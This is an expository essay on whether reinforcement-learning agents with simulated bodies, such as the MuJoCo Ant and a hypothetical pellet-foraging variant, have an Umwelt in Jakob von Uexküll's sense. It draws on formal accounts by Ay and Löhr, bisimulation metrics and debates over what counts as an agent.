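# Whether agents with simulated bodies have an Umwelt

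## What an Umwelt is and how a simulated agent works

An Umwelt is the world as it exists for a particular creature, made up of the parts of its surroundings that it can perceive and act on. In everyday German the word just means "environment". The Estonian-German biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) gave it this narrower meaning, which has since spread to philosophy, cognitive science and robotics.

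Uexküll wrote about the Umwelt of animals, and a newer question is whether the word also fits a learning program that controls a body inside a physics simulator or a game. Such a body may have legs, joints and a sense of touch, but these exist only as variables in a program. Some writers treat an Umwelt as a set of distinctions, which programs make all the time. Others require a certain kind of organization but allow it in any material. Still others reserve the word for living bodies that can be harmed or die, and regard the simulated case as one piece of code exchanging numbers with another. The answer depends on the details of what Uexküll meant and of what a simulator computes from one moment to the next.

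### The tick and its functional circles

*A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (Uexküll, 1934) describes the life of the female tick. After mating, she climbs to the tip of a twig and waits. She has no eyes and cannot hear, but her light-sensitive skin guides her upward. When a mammal passes below, she detects the butyric acid from its skin glands and lets go. If she lands on something warm, she searches for a hairless spot, bores in and drinks, but if it is cold, she has missed the mammal and climbs again. She does not taste the blood; in experiments with artificial membranes, ticks drank any fluid of the right temperature. After this meal she drops off, lays her eggs and dies.

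The tick's hunt consists of three loops, which Uexküll called functional circles. In each, a perceived cue triggers an action, and the action changes what the animal perceives next. *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) sets out the loops step by step. The smell of butyric acid makes the tick's legs release the twig, and she falls and hits the mammal's hair. The touch of the hair makes her run about until she reaches bare skin, and the warmth of the skin makes her start boring into it. Each action ends the cue that triggered it. In Uexküll's terms, the "effect mark" that the animal leaves on the object extinguishes the "perception mark" that it found there. The tick needs no idea of a mammal to do any of this. Ziemke and Sharkey point out that the mammal may exist for her only as three different things, one after another.

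Uexküll named the two halves of the loop. The *Merkwelt*, or perception world, contains everything the animal perceives, and the *Wirkwelt*, or effect world, everything it brings about. In a newer translation of the same book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, the two worlds "form one closed unit", and that unit is the Umwelt. The tick's Merkwelt holds the smell, the hair and the warmth; her Wirkwelt holds the drop, the run and the bite. (Strictly, the light that guides her up the twig belongs in the Merkwelt too. Uexküll's famous count of three covers only the cues that come from the mammal.)

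Uexküll contrasted the Umwelt with the *Umgebung*, the surroundings as an outside observer describes them. A walker in the same clearing sees a brown deer, hears it step on a branch and notices that rain is coming. None of that exists for the tick. Uexküll added that the surroundings we see around an animal are "nothing else but our own, human environment", so the tick's Umgebung is part of the observer's Umwelt.

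### A subject's world or a list of features

Uexküll used "Umwelt" to mean the world as a subject experiences it. He asked his readers to imagine a soap bubble around each animal in a meadow and to step inside, and he called what they would find there "the phenomenal world or the self-world of the animal". He was arguing against colleagues who regarded animals as machines. But the same book describes an animal's Umwelt as "only a piece cut out of its surroundings", and a zoologist can list what that piece contains without considering the animal's experience.

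Feiten (2020), in *Mind After Uexküll*, separates two uses of the word "Umwelt". "Type 1" Umwelt is the subset of physical features that an organism's body allows it to perceive and act on. "Type 2" is the world that the organism experiences. In this second sense, Uexküll followed Immanuel Kant, who held that the mind supplies the form of its own experience. Uexküll concluded that each individual animal constructs its world from the signals in its nerves. According to Feiten, Type 2 is central to Uexküll's project, but most of the later literature uses Type 1.

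Two of Feiten's examples show how far later uses of the term have moved from Uexküll's. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compares an organism's Umwelt to the list of situations that a bank of elevators has to distinguish, and calls it an engineering concept that does not yet have anything to do with consciousness. Andy Clark, also a philosopher, says that a simple robot has an Umwelt but need not experience any world. Uexküll would have found that a contradiction, since for him having an Umwelt and experiencing it were the same thing.

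Uexküll partly caused the confusion. *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* (Feiten, 2022) explains that he moved between an outside view, in which a scientist measures what an animal responds to, and a view from the inside, often without marking the switch. Saying that the senses select features makes sense from the outside but not from the inside, because experiences are not already there in the physical world for a sense organ to pick up. There is a strong case that Uexküll meant the experienced world, but that doesn't settle whether later writers can usefully apply the word "Umwelt" to the thinner notion.

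### One cycle in a physics simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program's policy so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is usually a neural network. The trials often take place in a physics simulator, a program that stores a description of bodies, joints and surfaces and computes how they move.

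MuJoCo is a widely used simulator, and Gymnasium is a library of standard tasks, some of which run on MuJoCo. Farama Foundation's *Ant* documents one of the most popular of these tasks, in which the simulated body has a torso, four two-part legs and eight motorized hinges. The body stands 75 cm tall and weighs 911 grams, which is very little for its size. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a physical robot with the same layout at a third of the scale that weighs 1.2 kg.

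Each cycle begins with the simulator state, the full list of numbers from which the simulator computes its next step. According to the *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's manual, the core of this state consists of positions, velocities, the internal states of any muscle-like actuators, and the clock. The Ant needs 14 velocities and 15 position numbers: three for the torso's location, four for its orientation and eight for the joint angles.

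The program computes an observation from the state, and the policy receives nothing else. The Ant's observation has 105 numbers: 13 positions, 14 velocities, and 78 external forces and torques, six for each of the 13 parts in the body model. The observation is more than three times as long as the state's 29 positions and velocities, but it contains less about where the Ant is because it omits the torso's two horizontal coordinates. The designers left them out so that training would favour a gait that works anywhere on the floor, and a single setting restores them.

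The policy turns the 105 numbers into eight, one per hinge, each between −1 and 1. The simulator then scales each of these eight values to a torque. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the torque range for the standard ant in Rllab, an older task library, as −150 to 150. It narrows the range to −30 to 30 for its own experiments, so the same policy output produces a fifth of the torque.

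Next comes the physics, in an order that MuJoCo's *Computation* lays down. The simulator works out where every body part is, checks which shapes touch, adds up the motor torques and other applied forces, and finally solves for the contact forces. These have to come last, because how hard the floor pushes on a foot depends on everything else that pushes on the body. The governing equation is

$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{\top} f$$

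Here $v$ stands for the velocities, so $\dot{v}$ stands for the accelerations; $M$ is the inertia of the body; $c$ collects gravity and the forces that arise from rotation; $\tau$ holds the motor torques and other applied forces; and $f$ holds the contact forces, which $J^{\top}$ converts into their effects on the joints. Contacts in MuJoCo are soft. A foot sinks slightly into the floor, and a solver finds the force that pushes it back. Once the accelerations are known, the simulator advances time by a small step $h$. In the simplest scheme,

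$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,\dot{v}_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_{t+h}$$

where $q$ stands for the positions. For the Ant $h$ is 0.01 seconds, and five such steps follow each action, so the policy acts once every 0.05 simulated seconds. The calculation involves no chance. If someone saves a state, reloads it and runs the step again with the same software on the same type of machine, the next state comes out identical.

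A few lines of code then compute the reward. In the version that the Farama Foundation documents, the reward at each step is the Ant's forward speed, plus 1 if the Ant is "healthy", minus 0.5 times the squared size of the action and 0.0005 times the squared size of the contact forces. "Healthy" means only that all the numbers in the state are finite and the torso is between 0.2 and 1 metre above the ground.

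The reward is not among the 105 numbers in the observation. It goes to the learning algorithm, which uses it to change the weights of the policy, the adjustable numbers inside the neural network. During training the policy draws its actions partly at random, and the algorithm strengthens whatever worked. In REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

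where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ is a small step size, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$, and $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards from time $t$ onward. The more reward followed an action, the harder the update pushes up its probability. Newer algorithms are far more efficient, but most still raise the probability of actions that led to more reward.

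An episode ends after 1,000 actions, which is 50 simulated seconds, or sooner if the torso leaves the healthy range. A reset then returns the body to its starting posture, with a little random noise in the positions and velocities so that episodes start differently. The reset does not change the weights. An agent that falls loses the reward it might have earned in the rest of the episode, but its body has no lasting damage.

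### Training a policy and running it

The policy's weights change during training, and engineers normally freeze them afterward. The reward then has no effect, so deleting the code that computes it would not change how the body walks. A simple policy of this kind also has no memory, so what happened ten seconds ago affects its next action only through the present observation.

Lupu and colleagues describe the usual practice in robotics as training in simulation and then deploying. They built their robot partly to study the alternative, in which learning continues while the machine is in use, and it learned to walk in about an hour from its own physical experience. Unlike a simulated agent, a real robot cannot read its true state directly, many of the contact forces in the Ant's observation are hard to measure on hardware, and someone has to carry out each reset by hand. A statement about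 what an agent can do may be true while it is learning and false once learning stops, or the reverse, because the agent changes with its history only while it is learning.

In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto usually count a robot's motors, linkages and sensors as parts of the environment, so the agent is only the decision-making program. Uexküll counts the sense organs and limbs as parts of the animal. The phrase "agent with a simulated body" follows his usage and includes both the policy and the body.

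### The forager

The forager is a hypothetical agent with the legs, motors and clock of the Gymnasium Ant, a standard simulated body. The food pellets and the sensor that detects them were invented for this example.

They stay close to existing benchmarks. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan et al., 2016) proposed a task in which the ant receives range readings for nearby food and bombs, and is rewarded for reaching food and penalized for reaching a bomb. In *Learning Goal Embeddings via Self-Play for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), those readings are 20 extra numbers. The task is still in use. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) scatters apples worth +1 and bombs worth −1 at random over a 20-by-20 world.

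The forager's arena measures 20 by 20 metres and contains eight pellets and no bombs. Each pellet is a ball 40 cm across, and the legs pass through it without resistance. The sensor sends out 20 horizontal rays from the torso, at the height of the pellets and 18 degrees apart. Each ray gives the distance to the first pellet it hits within five metres, or −1 if it hits nothing, as in MuJoCo's ray-casting code. When the torso comes within half a metre of a pellet, the program adds 1 to the reward and removes the pellet until the next reset.

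| Feature | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Torso, four legs, eight hinges | Standard Ant |
| Simulator state | 29 positions and velocities, 16 pellet coordinates, the clock | Pellets invented |
| Observation | 105 numbers from the body, 20 from the range sensor | Sensor invented |
| Output | Eight torque commands from −1 to 1 | Standard Ant |
| Time per action | 0.05 s | Standard Ant |
| Episode | 1,000 actions (50 s), less if the torso leaves the range 0.2–1 m | Standard Ant |
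| Reward | +1 per pellet, otherwise 0 | Invented |

Learning this from scratch would be hard, because a body that cannot walk almost never reaches a pellet. *Learning Goal Embeddings via Self-Play for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* reports that several algorithms failed to learn the original task at all. So suppose the forager first learned to walk, using the standard Ant's reward, and then learned to find pellets.

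Once the agent has learned, a pellet four metres away changes one reading from −1 to about 4. The torques change, the body turns and walks towards the pellet, and the reading shrinks as the body gets closer. At half a metre the pellet disappears and the reading returns to −1. The cue has led to an action that removed it, so the loop resembles, in outline, one of the tick's functional circles.

The contrast between Umwelt and Umgebung also applies to the forager. Someone watching on a screen may see green pellets on a grey floor, but the forager's observation doesn't include colour. The simulator state contains every pellet's coordinates, but the forager receives none of them. At four metres, neighbouring rays are about 1.25 metres apart, so a pellet can lie between two of them without changing any reading. In one respect the forager is easier to study than any animal, because anyone can print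 out the 125 numbers that reach its policy, whereas a biologist has to infer from experiments what the tick senses.

### Three senses of the word

Feiten's two types don't separately address whether anything in an agent's surroundings matters to the agent. To sort the debate, this report distinguishes three senses of "Umwelt", one of which covers that question. This division does not come from Uexküll.

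In the *functional sense*, an agent's Umwelt consists of the differences in its surroundings that it can register and use. Dennett's elevators have an Umwelt in this sense, which can be defined mathematically. In the *significance sense*, an Umwelt is a world in which things are good or bad for the agent itself. The philosopher Evan Thompson, whose account Feiten discusses, uses this sense when he writes that organisms turn their physical surroundings into "an environment of significance and valence". In the *experiential sense*, an Umwelt is a world that the agent feels or lives through from its own point of view. This sense was Uexküll's main concern.

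Thompson does not separate significance from experience, since for him the world that matters to an organism is also the world it experiences. Uexküll at one point does separate them. When discussing the tick, he declines to ask how butyric acid tastes or smells to it and notes only that the acid is biologically significant.

The forager has an Umwelt in the functional sense almost by construction, because pellets change its readings and the readings change its movements. One can check this by fixing all 20 range readings at −1, which stops the foraging.

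Whether the pellets are good *for the forager* is a separate question. The forager has no energy store, and its body is in no better condition after eight pellets than after none. If the designer changes the reward from +1 to −1 and trains the policy again, the same body will steer around the pellets it used to approach. Every number in the table is consistent with two views. One is that the pellets are good only from the designer's point of view. The other is that training has made pellets matter to the forager much as evolution made butyric acid matter to the tick, who did not choose her preferences either.

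Settling that disagreement would not settle whether the forager experiences anything. Suppose the designer adds an energy store that pellets refill, and permanently deletes the policy when the store runs out. That might persuade the doubtful reader that pellets are now good for the forager, but the reader could still ask whether it feels hunger. Conversely, a creature that perceived a world but was indifferent to everything in it seems at least conceivable. Thompson would deny that a living thing can have experience without anything being good or bad for it, or the reverse, but he needs an argument for that, because it does not follow from the definitions alone. Clark's description of a robot that has an Umwelt but experiences no world is contradictory only if both halves refer to an Umwelt in the same sense. The robot has an Umwelt in the functional sense and may lack one in the experiential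 sense, and Clark's remark leaves open whether anything is good or bad for it.

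## An Umwelt as the distinctions an agent can make

Ay and Löhr (2015), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, use probability theory to derive an exact mathematical definition of Umwelt in the functional sense from Uexküll's functional circle. The definition does not depend on what the agent is made of, so an agent with a simulated body has an Umwelt under this definition, just as a tick does. A thermostat also has one, and many readers will therefore think the definition leaves something out.

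### The loop as four processes

Ay and Löhr divide the functional circle into four synchronized processes: the world, the sensors, the agent and the actuators. "Agent" here means only the internal state of the controller. The processes are connected by four Markov kernels, rules that assign a probability to every possible output for a given input. With finitely many inputs and outputs, a kernel is a table whose rows each add up to 1. Engineers use the same kernels to describe noisy communication channels. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014) makes this comparison and adds that an embodied agent knows the world only through this closed loop of signals.

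| Kernel | Input | Output | In the forager |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | World state | Sensor reading | Code that computes the 125 observation numbers |
| $\varphi$ | Reading and previous internal state | New internal state | Inner layers of the network |
| $\pi$ | Internal state | Action | Output layer, which gives eight torque commands |
| $\alpha$ | Action and world state | Next world state | Five physics steps, plus the removal of collected pellets |

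The probabilities can all be 0 or 1, so a deterministic simulator fits the scheme. In this table, the forager's legs are part of the world, because the sensors have to read the joint angles just as they read the distance to a pellet.

### Classes, distinctions and σ-algebras

The world states are those that an outside observer could tell apart, so they describe what Uexküll called the Umgebung. Ay and Löhr put two world states in the same class if the agent cannot tell them apart, and these classes are the states of the agent's own world.

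A *distinction* is any set of world states for which knowing the class of the world's state is enough to decide whether that state is in the set. Suppose an agent sorts its surroundings into dark, dim and bright. "Bright" is a distinction, and so is "dark or bright", because each class falls wholly inside it or wholly outside. With $n$ classes there are $2^n$ distinctions, counting the empty set and the set of everything. If the number of classes is finite, the classes and the full list of distinctions each determine the other.

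This correspondence fails when there are infinitely many classes. For example, suppose a position can be any number between 0 and 1. One agent can check whether the position is on any given list of points, even an infinite list. A second agent can do that and can also tell whether the position lies in the left half. Both can separate any two points, so they have the same classes, with each point in a class of its own. But the first agent cannot make the distinction "left half", because no list contains all the points of an interval.

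Ay and Löhr therefore work with the distinctions directly and require them to form a σ-algebra. This is a collection of sets that obeys three rules: it contains the empty set; if it contains a set, it contains everything outside that set as well; and if it contains each set in a list, it contains their union. In everyday terms, an agent that can tell whether A holds can also tell whether A fails, and an agent that can recognize A and B separately can recognize "A or B". (A digital computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a simulator has finitely many states and classes would do. The σ-algebra earns its place with animals, and with the idealized physics that a simulator approximates.)

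### A corridor of four cells

A sensor reading gives an agent some distinctions at once. Others emerge only when the agent acts and sees what happens. Ay and Löhr collect both kinds in a σ-algebra called $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ext}}$, which they build in rounds:

$$\mathcal{W}_0 = \sigma(\beta), \qquad \mathcal{W}_n = \sigma\big(\alpha_a(\cdot\,; B) : a \in A,\; B \in \mathcal{W}_{n-1}\big), \qquad \mathcal{W}_{\text{ext}} = \sigma\Big(\bigcup_n \mathcal{W}_n\Big)$$

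Here $\sigma(\beta)$ represents the distinctions the sensor makes immediately, and $\alpha_a(w; B)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the world from state $w$ into the set $B$. Round $n$ separates two states if some action has a different probability of leading from each state into a set that the previous round picked out.

A small example illustrates the procedure. A corridor has four cells in a row, and its wall is either all red or all blue, so the agent's position and the wall's color give eight possible world states. The agent has one sensor, which fires only in cell 4. It can move left or right, and it stays in place if it moves into an end wall.

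The sensor alone gives two classes, cell 4 and everywhere else. Round one looks for the states from which an action leads into cell 4. Moving right does so from cell 3, and also from cell 4 because of the end wall, while moving left never does. The new distinction is cells 3 and 4 against cells 1 and 2. Joined to what the sensor already gave, it makes three classes. (On its own, round one would merge cells 3 and 4. The formula builds each round from the round before it, and only the union of all rounds gives the final classes.)

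Round two identifies the states from which an action leads to either cell 3 or cell 4. Moving right leads there from cells 2, 3 and 4, and moving left only from cell 4. The result for moving right separates cell 1 from cell 2, so there are now four classes. Further rounds add no distinctions, because each move takes all the states in a cell to the same cell.

| Stage | New distinction | Classes (by cell) | Distinctions in total |
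|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor alone | 4 against the rest | {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 4 |
| After round one | 3 and 4 against 1 and 2 | {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 8 |
| After round two | 1 against the rest | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 16 |
| After round three | None | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 16 |

The colour affects neither the sensor nor the result of any move, so each of the four classes still contains a red state and a blue one. An outside observer who sees the wall can make 256 distinctions among the eight states, and the agent can make 16 of them.

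The forager's world has the same structure on a larger scale. A pellet eight metres away changes none of the forager's range readings until the forager walks close enough, so the pellet's position enters $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ext}}$ in a later round, as the difference between cells 1 and 2 did. The pellets' colour never enters, and neither do the standard Ant's horizontal coordinates on its uniform floor. Ay and Löhr connect the immediate distinctions with what Uexküll called the simple world-as-sensed and the later ones with its "higher grades".

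A second agent in the same corridor might sense only the colour of the wall. It would have two classes, red and blue, however much it moved. The two agents would share only trivial distinctions, although they walk the same four cells. They are a small example of Uexküll's meadow, in which each animal lives inside its own soap bubble.

### The view from inside

To compute $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ext}}$ one has to know $\alpha$, the mechanism of the world. The designer of a simulator can read it in the source code, but the agent cannot. Ay and Löhr therefore define a second σ-algebra, $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$, from sensor readings alone. Fix a sequence of actions, start the world in state $w$, and write $P^{a_1, a_2, \dots}(w)$ for the probabilities of all the sequences of readings that could follow. Two states are equivalent if no choice of actions makes these probabilities differ:

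$$w \sim w' \iff P^{a_1, a_2, \dots}(w) = P^{a_1, a_2, \dots}(w') \ \text{ for every } a_1, a_2, \dots$$

In the corridor this gives the same four classes, since an agent that keeps moving right finds its sensor firing after zero, one, two or three steps. In other worlds $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ is smaller. Ay and Löhr's example has five states and an agent that only watches. In states 1, 4 and 5 the sensor shows 0 or 1 like a fair coin; in state 2 it always shows 0, and in state 3 always 1. State 1 leads to state 2 or 3 with equal chance, both of those lead to state 4, and states 4 and 5 last forever. An agent that starts in state 1 sees a coin toss, then a 0 or a 1 with equal chance, then coin tosses forever. This looks the same as starting in state 4 or 5. The agent can't distinguish the three states by watching, so $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ groups them together. $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ext}}$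 separates state 1 from the other two because it leads to states 2 and 3, which give different sensor readings.

Ay and Löhr choose $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ as the Umwelt. They prove that there is always another mechanism that produces exactly the same readings but relies only on distinctions in $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$. The proof needs technical conditions that every finite world meets. In the example, state 1 could lead straight to state 4 and the agent would never find out, so the agent can't tell that $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ leaves anything out. The choice also suits Uexküll, who wanted to describe the animal's own world rather than a zoologist's inventory of it.

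Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, use the same freedom to design simulated worlds for testing AI agents before deployment. They point out that simulating the quantum dynamics of the whole planet to test a simple robot would be absurd, because most of it could never affect the robot. The simulation only has to reproduce the agent's *interface*, meaning the probabilities of all outcomes given all sequences of actions. Many different world models generate the same interface, and no agent can tell them apart, however capable it is, so a tester may pick the model that needs the least compute or is easiest to interpret. If $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ is the right definition of an Umwelt, two simulators with the same interface give an agent equivalent Umwelten, and so would a simulator and a physical arena whose readings matched perfectly.

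Still, $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ does not depend on the agent's policy, which is odd for something that should belong to an agent. It covers every sequence of actions that the body could carry out, so an untrained forager that twitches on the spot has the same $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ as a trained one. The enactive tradition in cognitive science sets a stricter standard. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes perceiving, in this tradition, as mastering how one's movements change one's sensations. $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ includes every difference that such mastery could reveal, whether or not the agent has mastered anything.

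For agents without memory, Ay and Löhr also construct a σ-algebra that depends on the policy, although they do not propose it as the Umwelt. It is based only on the actions the policy might choose in each state. In the corridor, a policy that always moves right yields all four classes, but one that always moves left yields only the sensor's two, because moving left never leads into cell 4.

### The passive observer and the blind actor

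Uexküll did not say how to combine the perception world and the effect world mathematically. Ay and Löhr consider two obvious ways to do this and try them on two extreme agents, a passive observer that cannot act and a blind actor that has no sensors.

One definition of the Umwelt keeps only the distinctions found in both the perception world and the effect world. Under this definition, the passive observer has no Umwelt because its effect world is empty, and Ay and Löhr object that an agent that can make distinctions ought to have one. The other definition merges the two worlds. The blind actor's Umwelt then includes every effect it produces, although only someone else could notice those effects. $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ avoids both results because it includes at least the perception world for the passive observer and contains no distinctions for the blind actor.

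The passive observer may distinguish more than its sensor shows at any one moment. Suppose a conveyor belt carries the corridor agent one cell to the right at each step, and the agent cannot control its movement. It still distinguishes all four classes, because the number of steps before the sensor fires depends on where it started.

It is doubtful that Uexküll would have accepted this, because a passive observer never closes the functional circle. By Ay and Löhr's definition a security camera bolted to a wall has a rich Umwelt. They defend the asymmetry by treating perception as primary and action as a way of enlarging it, which is a reasonable account of *distinctions* but gives up the unity that Uexküll insisted on. (Empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses, would be zero for both extreme agents.)

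### Which distinctions matter

An Umwelt in this sense gives every distinction the same standing, so the difference between cells 1 and 2 counts as much as the difference between food and poison. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) had already proposed a formal account that gives some differences priority. It takes the word "lifeworld" from phenomenological sociology, the study of everyday life as people experience it, and uses it for an environment described in terms of the activities that go on there. A kitchen is a different lifeworld for a chef than for a mechanic, and cupboards, window sills and the spaces under chairs mean different things to the cats and people who share a house.

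Their central tool is the *reduction*, a map $\rho$ from a detailed environment to a simpler one that leaves out some of the differences. (They write it $\pi$, the letter that stands for the policy here.) In its simplest form, each action $a'$ in the detailed environment has a counterpart $a$ in the simple one such that, for every detailed state $s'$,

$$\rho(a'(s')) = a(\rho(s'))$$

Acting and then simplifying has to give the same result as simplifying and then acting. In the coloured corridor, forgetting the colour meets this condition. Forgetting everything except whether the agent is in cell 4 does not, because moving right from "not in cell 4" sometimes leads to cell 4 and sometimes doesn't. The construction of $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ext}}$ needed extra rounds for the same reason. Agre and Horswill also use a corridor to illustrate environments, with a robot moving along a row of numbered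 offices.

Agre and Horswill also leave out distinctions that the task doesn't require, even when the agent could perceive them. Their program Toast simulates a short-order cook in a kitchen stocked with eggs, pans, butter and spatulas. Simulated customers order dishes, and an egg for scrambling goes from fresh to broken to beaten to cooked. The program has a separate record for each egg, but any of them can satisfy an order for a cooked egg, so the eggs are interchangeable for the task.

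An agent's habits also add structure. Toast stores no plans, but in one version it keeps the eggs it is cooking on the counter or in the pan and leaves idle eggs in the refrigerator, so an egg's location shows whether it is in use. That difference in location matters only because of the cook's habits. $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ does not capture this difference, because it does not depend on the agent's habits.

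Toast's lifeworld contains what is relevant to cooking breakfast, but only the customers want the breakfast. Nothing in the formalism makes the cooking matter to Toast.

### Bisimulation and reward

Reinforcement learning can also group states, using rewards and a relation called *bisimulation*. Robin Milner and David Park introduced bisimulation around 1980 in the theory of concurrent processes, according to *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities into the same classes of states. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) describe how to find these classes by starting with all states in one group, splitting it wherever rewards differ, and continuing to split wherever actions lead to different groups.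 The corridor procedure works the same way, but with sensor readings instead of rewards. In a finite world, the classes of $\mathcal{W}_{\text{ext}}$ are exactly those that bisimulation would produce with sensor readings in place of rewards.

Now suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 in cell 4 if the wall is red, and no reward otherwise. The four red states are all distinct, because each is a different distance from the reward. The four blue states form a single class, because a blue corridor never gives a reward. These five classes differ from the agent's four in which states they group together, as well as in number. They now depend on the wall's colour, which the agent cannot see, and no longer distinguish positions in a blue corridor, although the agent can work out where it is.

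The distinctions an agent can make therefore depend on whether it receives the reward as an input. Rosas and colleagues allow an agent's inputs to include a reward signal along with the observation. If the corridor agent gets such a signal, it can distinguish all eight states, because visiting cell 4 reveals the colour. The forager's reward goes to the learning algorithm and not to the policy. Whether the reward belongs to the forager's Umwelt then depends on whether the agent includes the learning algorithm, and the mathematics takes the agent's boundary as given.

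Engineers use bisimulation to keep irrelevant detail out of an agent's internal model. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to track the road and the traffic lights but not the leaves on nearby trees. The method groups *histories* of observations and actions rather than world states, so it cannot use anything the agent has had no chance to sense. It trains a compact internal state to predict the reward and the next internal state, without having to reconstruct the image. On simulated bodies with distracting video added to the scene, it earned the highest average return of the methods compared. It also worked on a 100-link swimming robot with 401 numbers in its observation. The theory guarantees only that the internal state keeps enough information, so a model that remembered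 everything would also satisfy the theorems. Irrelevant details such as the leaves are left out because the internal state has limited capacity.

Exact classes have a further drawback. Ferns and colleagues object that bisimulation separates two states over the slightest difference in reward or probability, and they replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance:

$$d(s, s') = \max_{a}\big(c_R\,|r^a_s - r^a_{s'}| + c_T\, D(P^a_s, P^a_{s'})\big)$$

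Here $r^a_s$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $P^a_s$ gives the probabilities of the next states, $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $c_R$ and $c_T$ are weights. The objection applies equally to $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$. If a sensor fires with probability 0.500 in one state and 0.501 in another, the two states fall into different classes, although telling them apart would take on the order of a million readings. A graded version would be a more believable account of what a real agent can notice.

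### The thermostat

An old-fashioned wall thermostat has a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a contact below 20 °C. It has a one-bit sensor and two actions, heater on and heater off, but its Umwelt under $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ has far more than two classes. With the heater on, a room at 17 °C takes longer to reach 20 °C than a room at 19 °C, so the sequences of readings differ, and $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ separates the two temperatures just as it separates cells 1 and 2. If the heater warms the room at a steady rate, $\mathcal{W}_{\text{int}}$ separates every temperature below 20 °C from every other. Yet the strip keeps the contact closed at both 17 °C and 19 °C, and no part of the device measures how long the room takes to warm.

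Ay and Löhr say that they do not address how an agent's apparatus might physically make a distinction, and that the distinctions need not involve conscious experience. In one of their examples, an agent has a sensor for A and a sensor for B. The two readings together logically determine whether both A and B hold, but the agent may have no mechanism that responds to the combination. Their definition therefore sets an upper limit on what an agent could learn through a given body. It is broader than the functional sense of Umwelt, which requires that the agent can *use* a difference.

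A simple repair is to count only the differences that change what the agent does. The thermostat then has two classes, as does a corridor agent without memory, which must respond the same way in cells 1, 2 and 3. The forager still has a great many. The thermostat still has a tiny Umwelt, but someone who wants only the functional sense can accept that, as Dennett does with his elevators. The thermostat is a serious objection only to those who expect an Umwelt in the functional sense to involve significance or experience as well.

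Another way to exclude thermostats is to require that anything with an Umwelt be an agent in some demanding sense. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) doubt that this can work as an objective test. On the standard account they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that each condition holds only relative to an observer's choices. For example, an observer can draw the boundary of a learning program around the whole network or only its last few layers, and can describe a broken thermostat stuck at 20 °C as having 20 °C as its goal. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave the formal definition of a frame to later work. It shows that many descriptions are possible, but not that they are equally good, and Abel and colleagues themselves mention explanatory usefulness as a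 way of choosing between them. Still, anyone who says that the forager is plainly an agent and the thermostat plainly isn't now has to justify that claim.

There are two proposals for where to draw that line. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A finished thermostat would carry on as before if someone altered the heater, so it is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that designed it is one. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most reinforcement learning agents, which change their policy only if someone retrains them. By this definition, the frozen forager is not an agent. The tick may well not be one either, since she drinks any fluid of the right temperature and shows little sign of adjusting to what it does for her, although her species adapts over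 generations. Because the tick is Uexküll's favourite example of an animal with an Umwelt, a test she might fail is a poor test for having one.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin draws the line elsewhere, arguing that reinforcement learning gives rise to goals and that supervised learning, which trains a program to match given answers, does not. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, so it produces systems that exploit the effects of what they do now on what they will receive later. The forager meets this criterion because turning towards a distant pellet brings a reward only several seconds afterwards. The thermostat does not, because it has had no such training. This proposal classifies systems by how they came to behave as they do, and it sorts the cases better than the other proposal.

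### Whether reward makes things matter to the agent

If reinforcement learning produces goals, reward might supply the significance that bare distinctions lack. Reward can differ from what the designer wants, although the usual objection to this view assumes that it only records the designer's wishes. A designer may want pellets brought to a corner of the arena but write code that rewards touching them. Training will then produce a forager that touches pellets and ignores the corner. Its behaviour follows the reward in the code, so its goal, if it has one, is not simply the designer's preference.

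It is harder to show that a goal makes anything good or bad for the agent, and bisimulation cannot show this. If the red corridor gives a reward of −1 instead of +1, the five classes stay the same, because states that earned equal rewards before still do. The classes show which differences affect the reward, but not whether the reward is positive or negative. If the reward is zero everywhere, all states become bisimilar, so by this measure no differences matter, even though the agent's body and senses have not changed.

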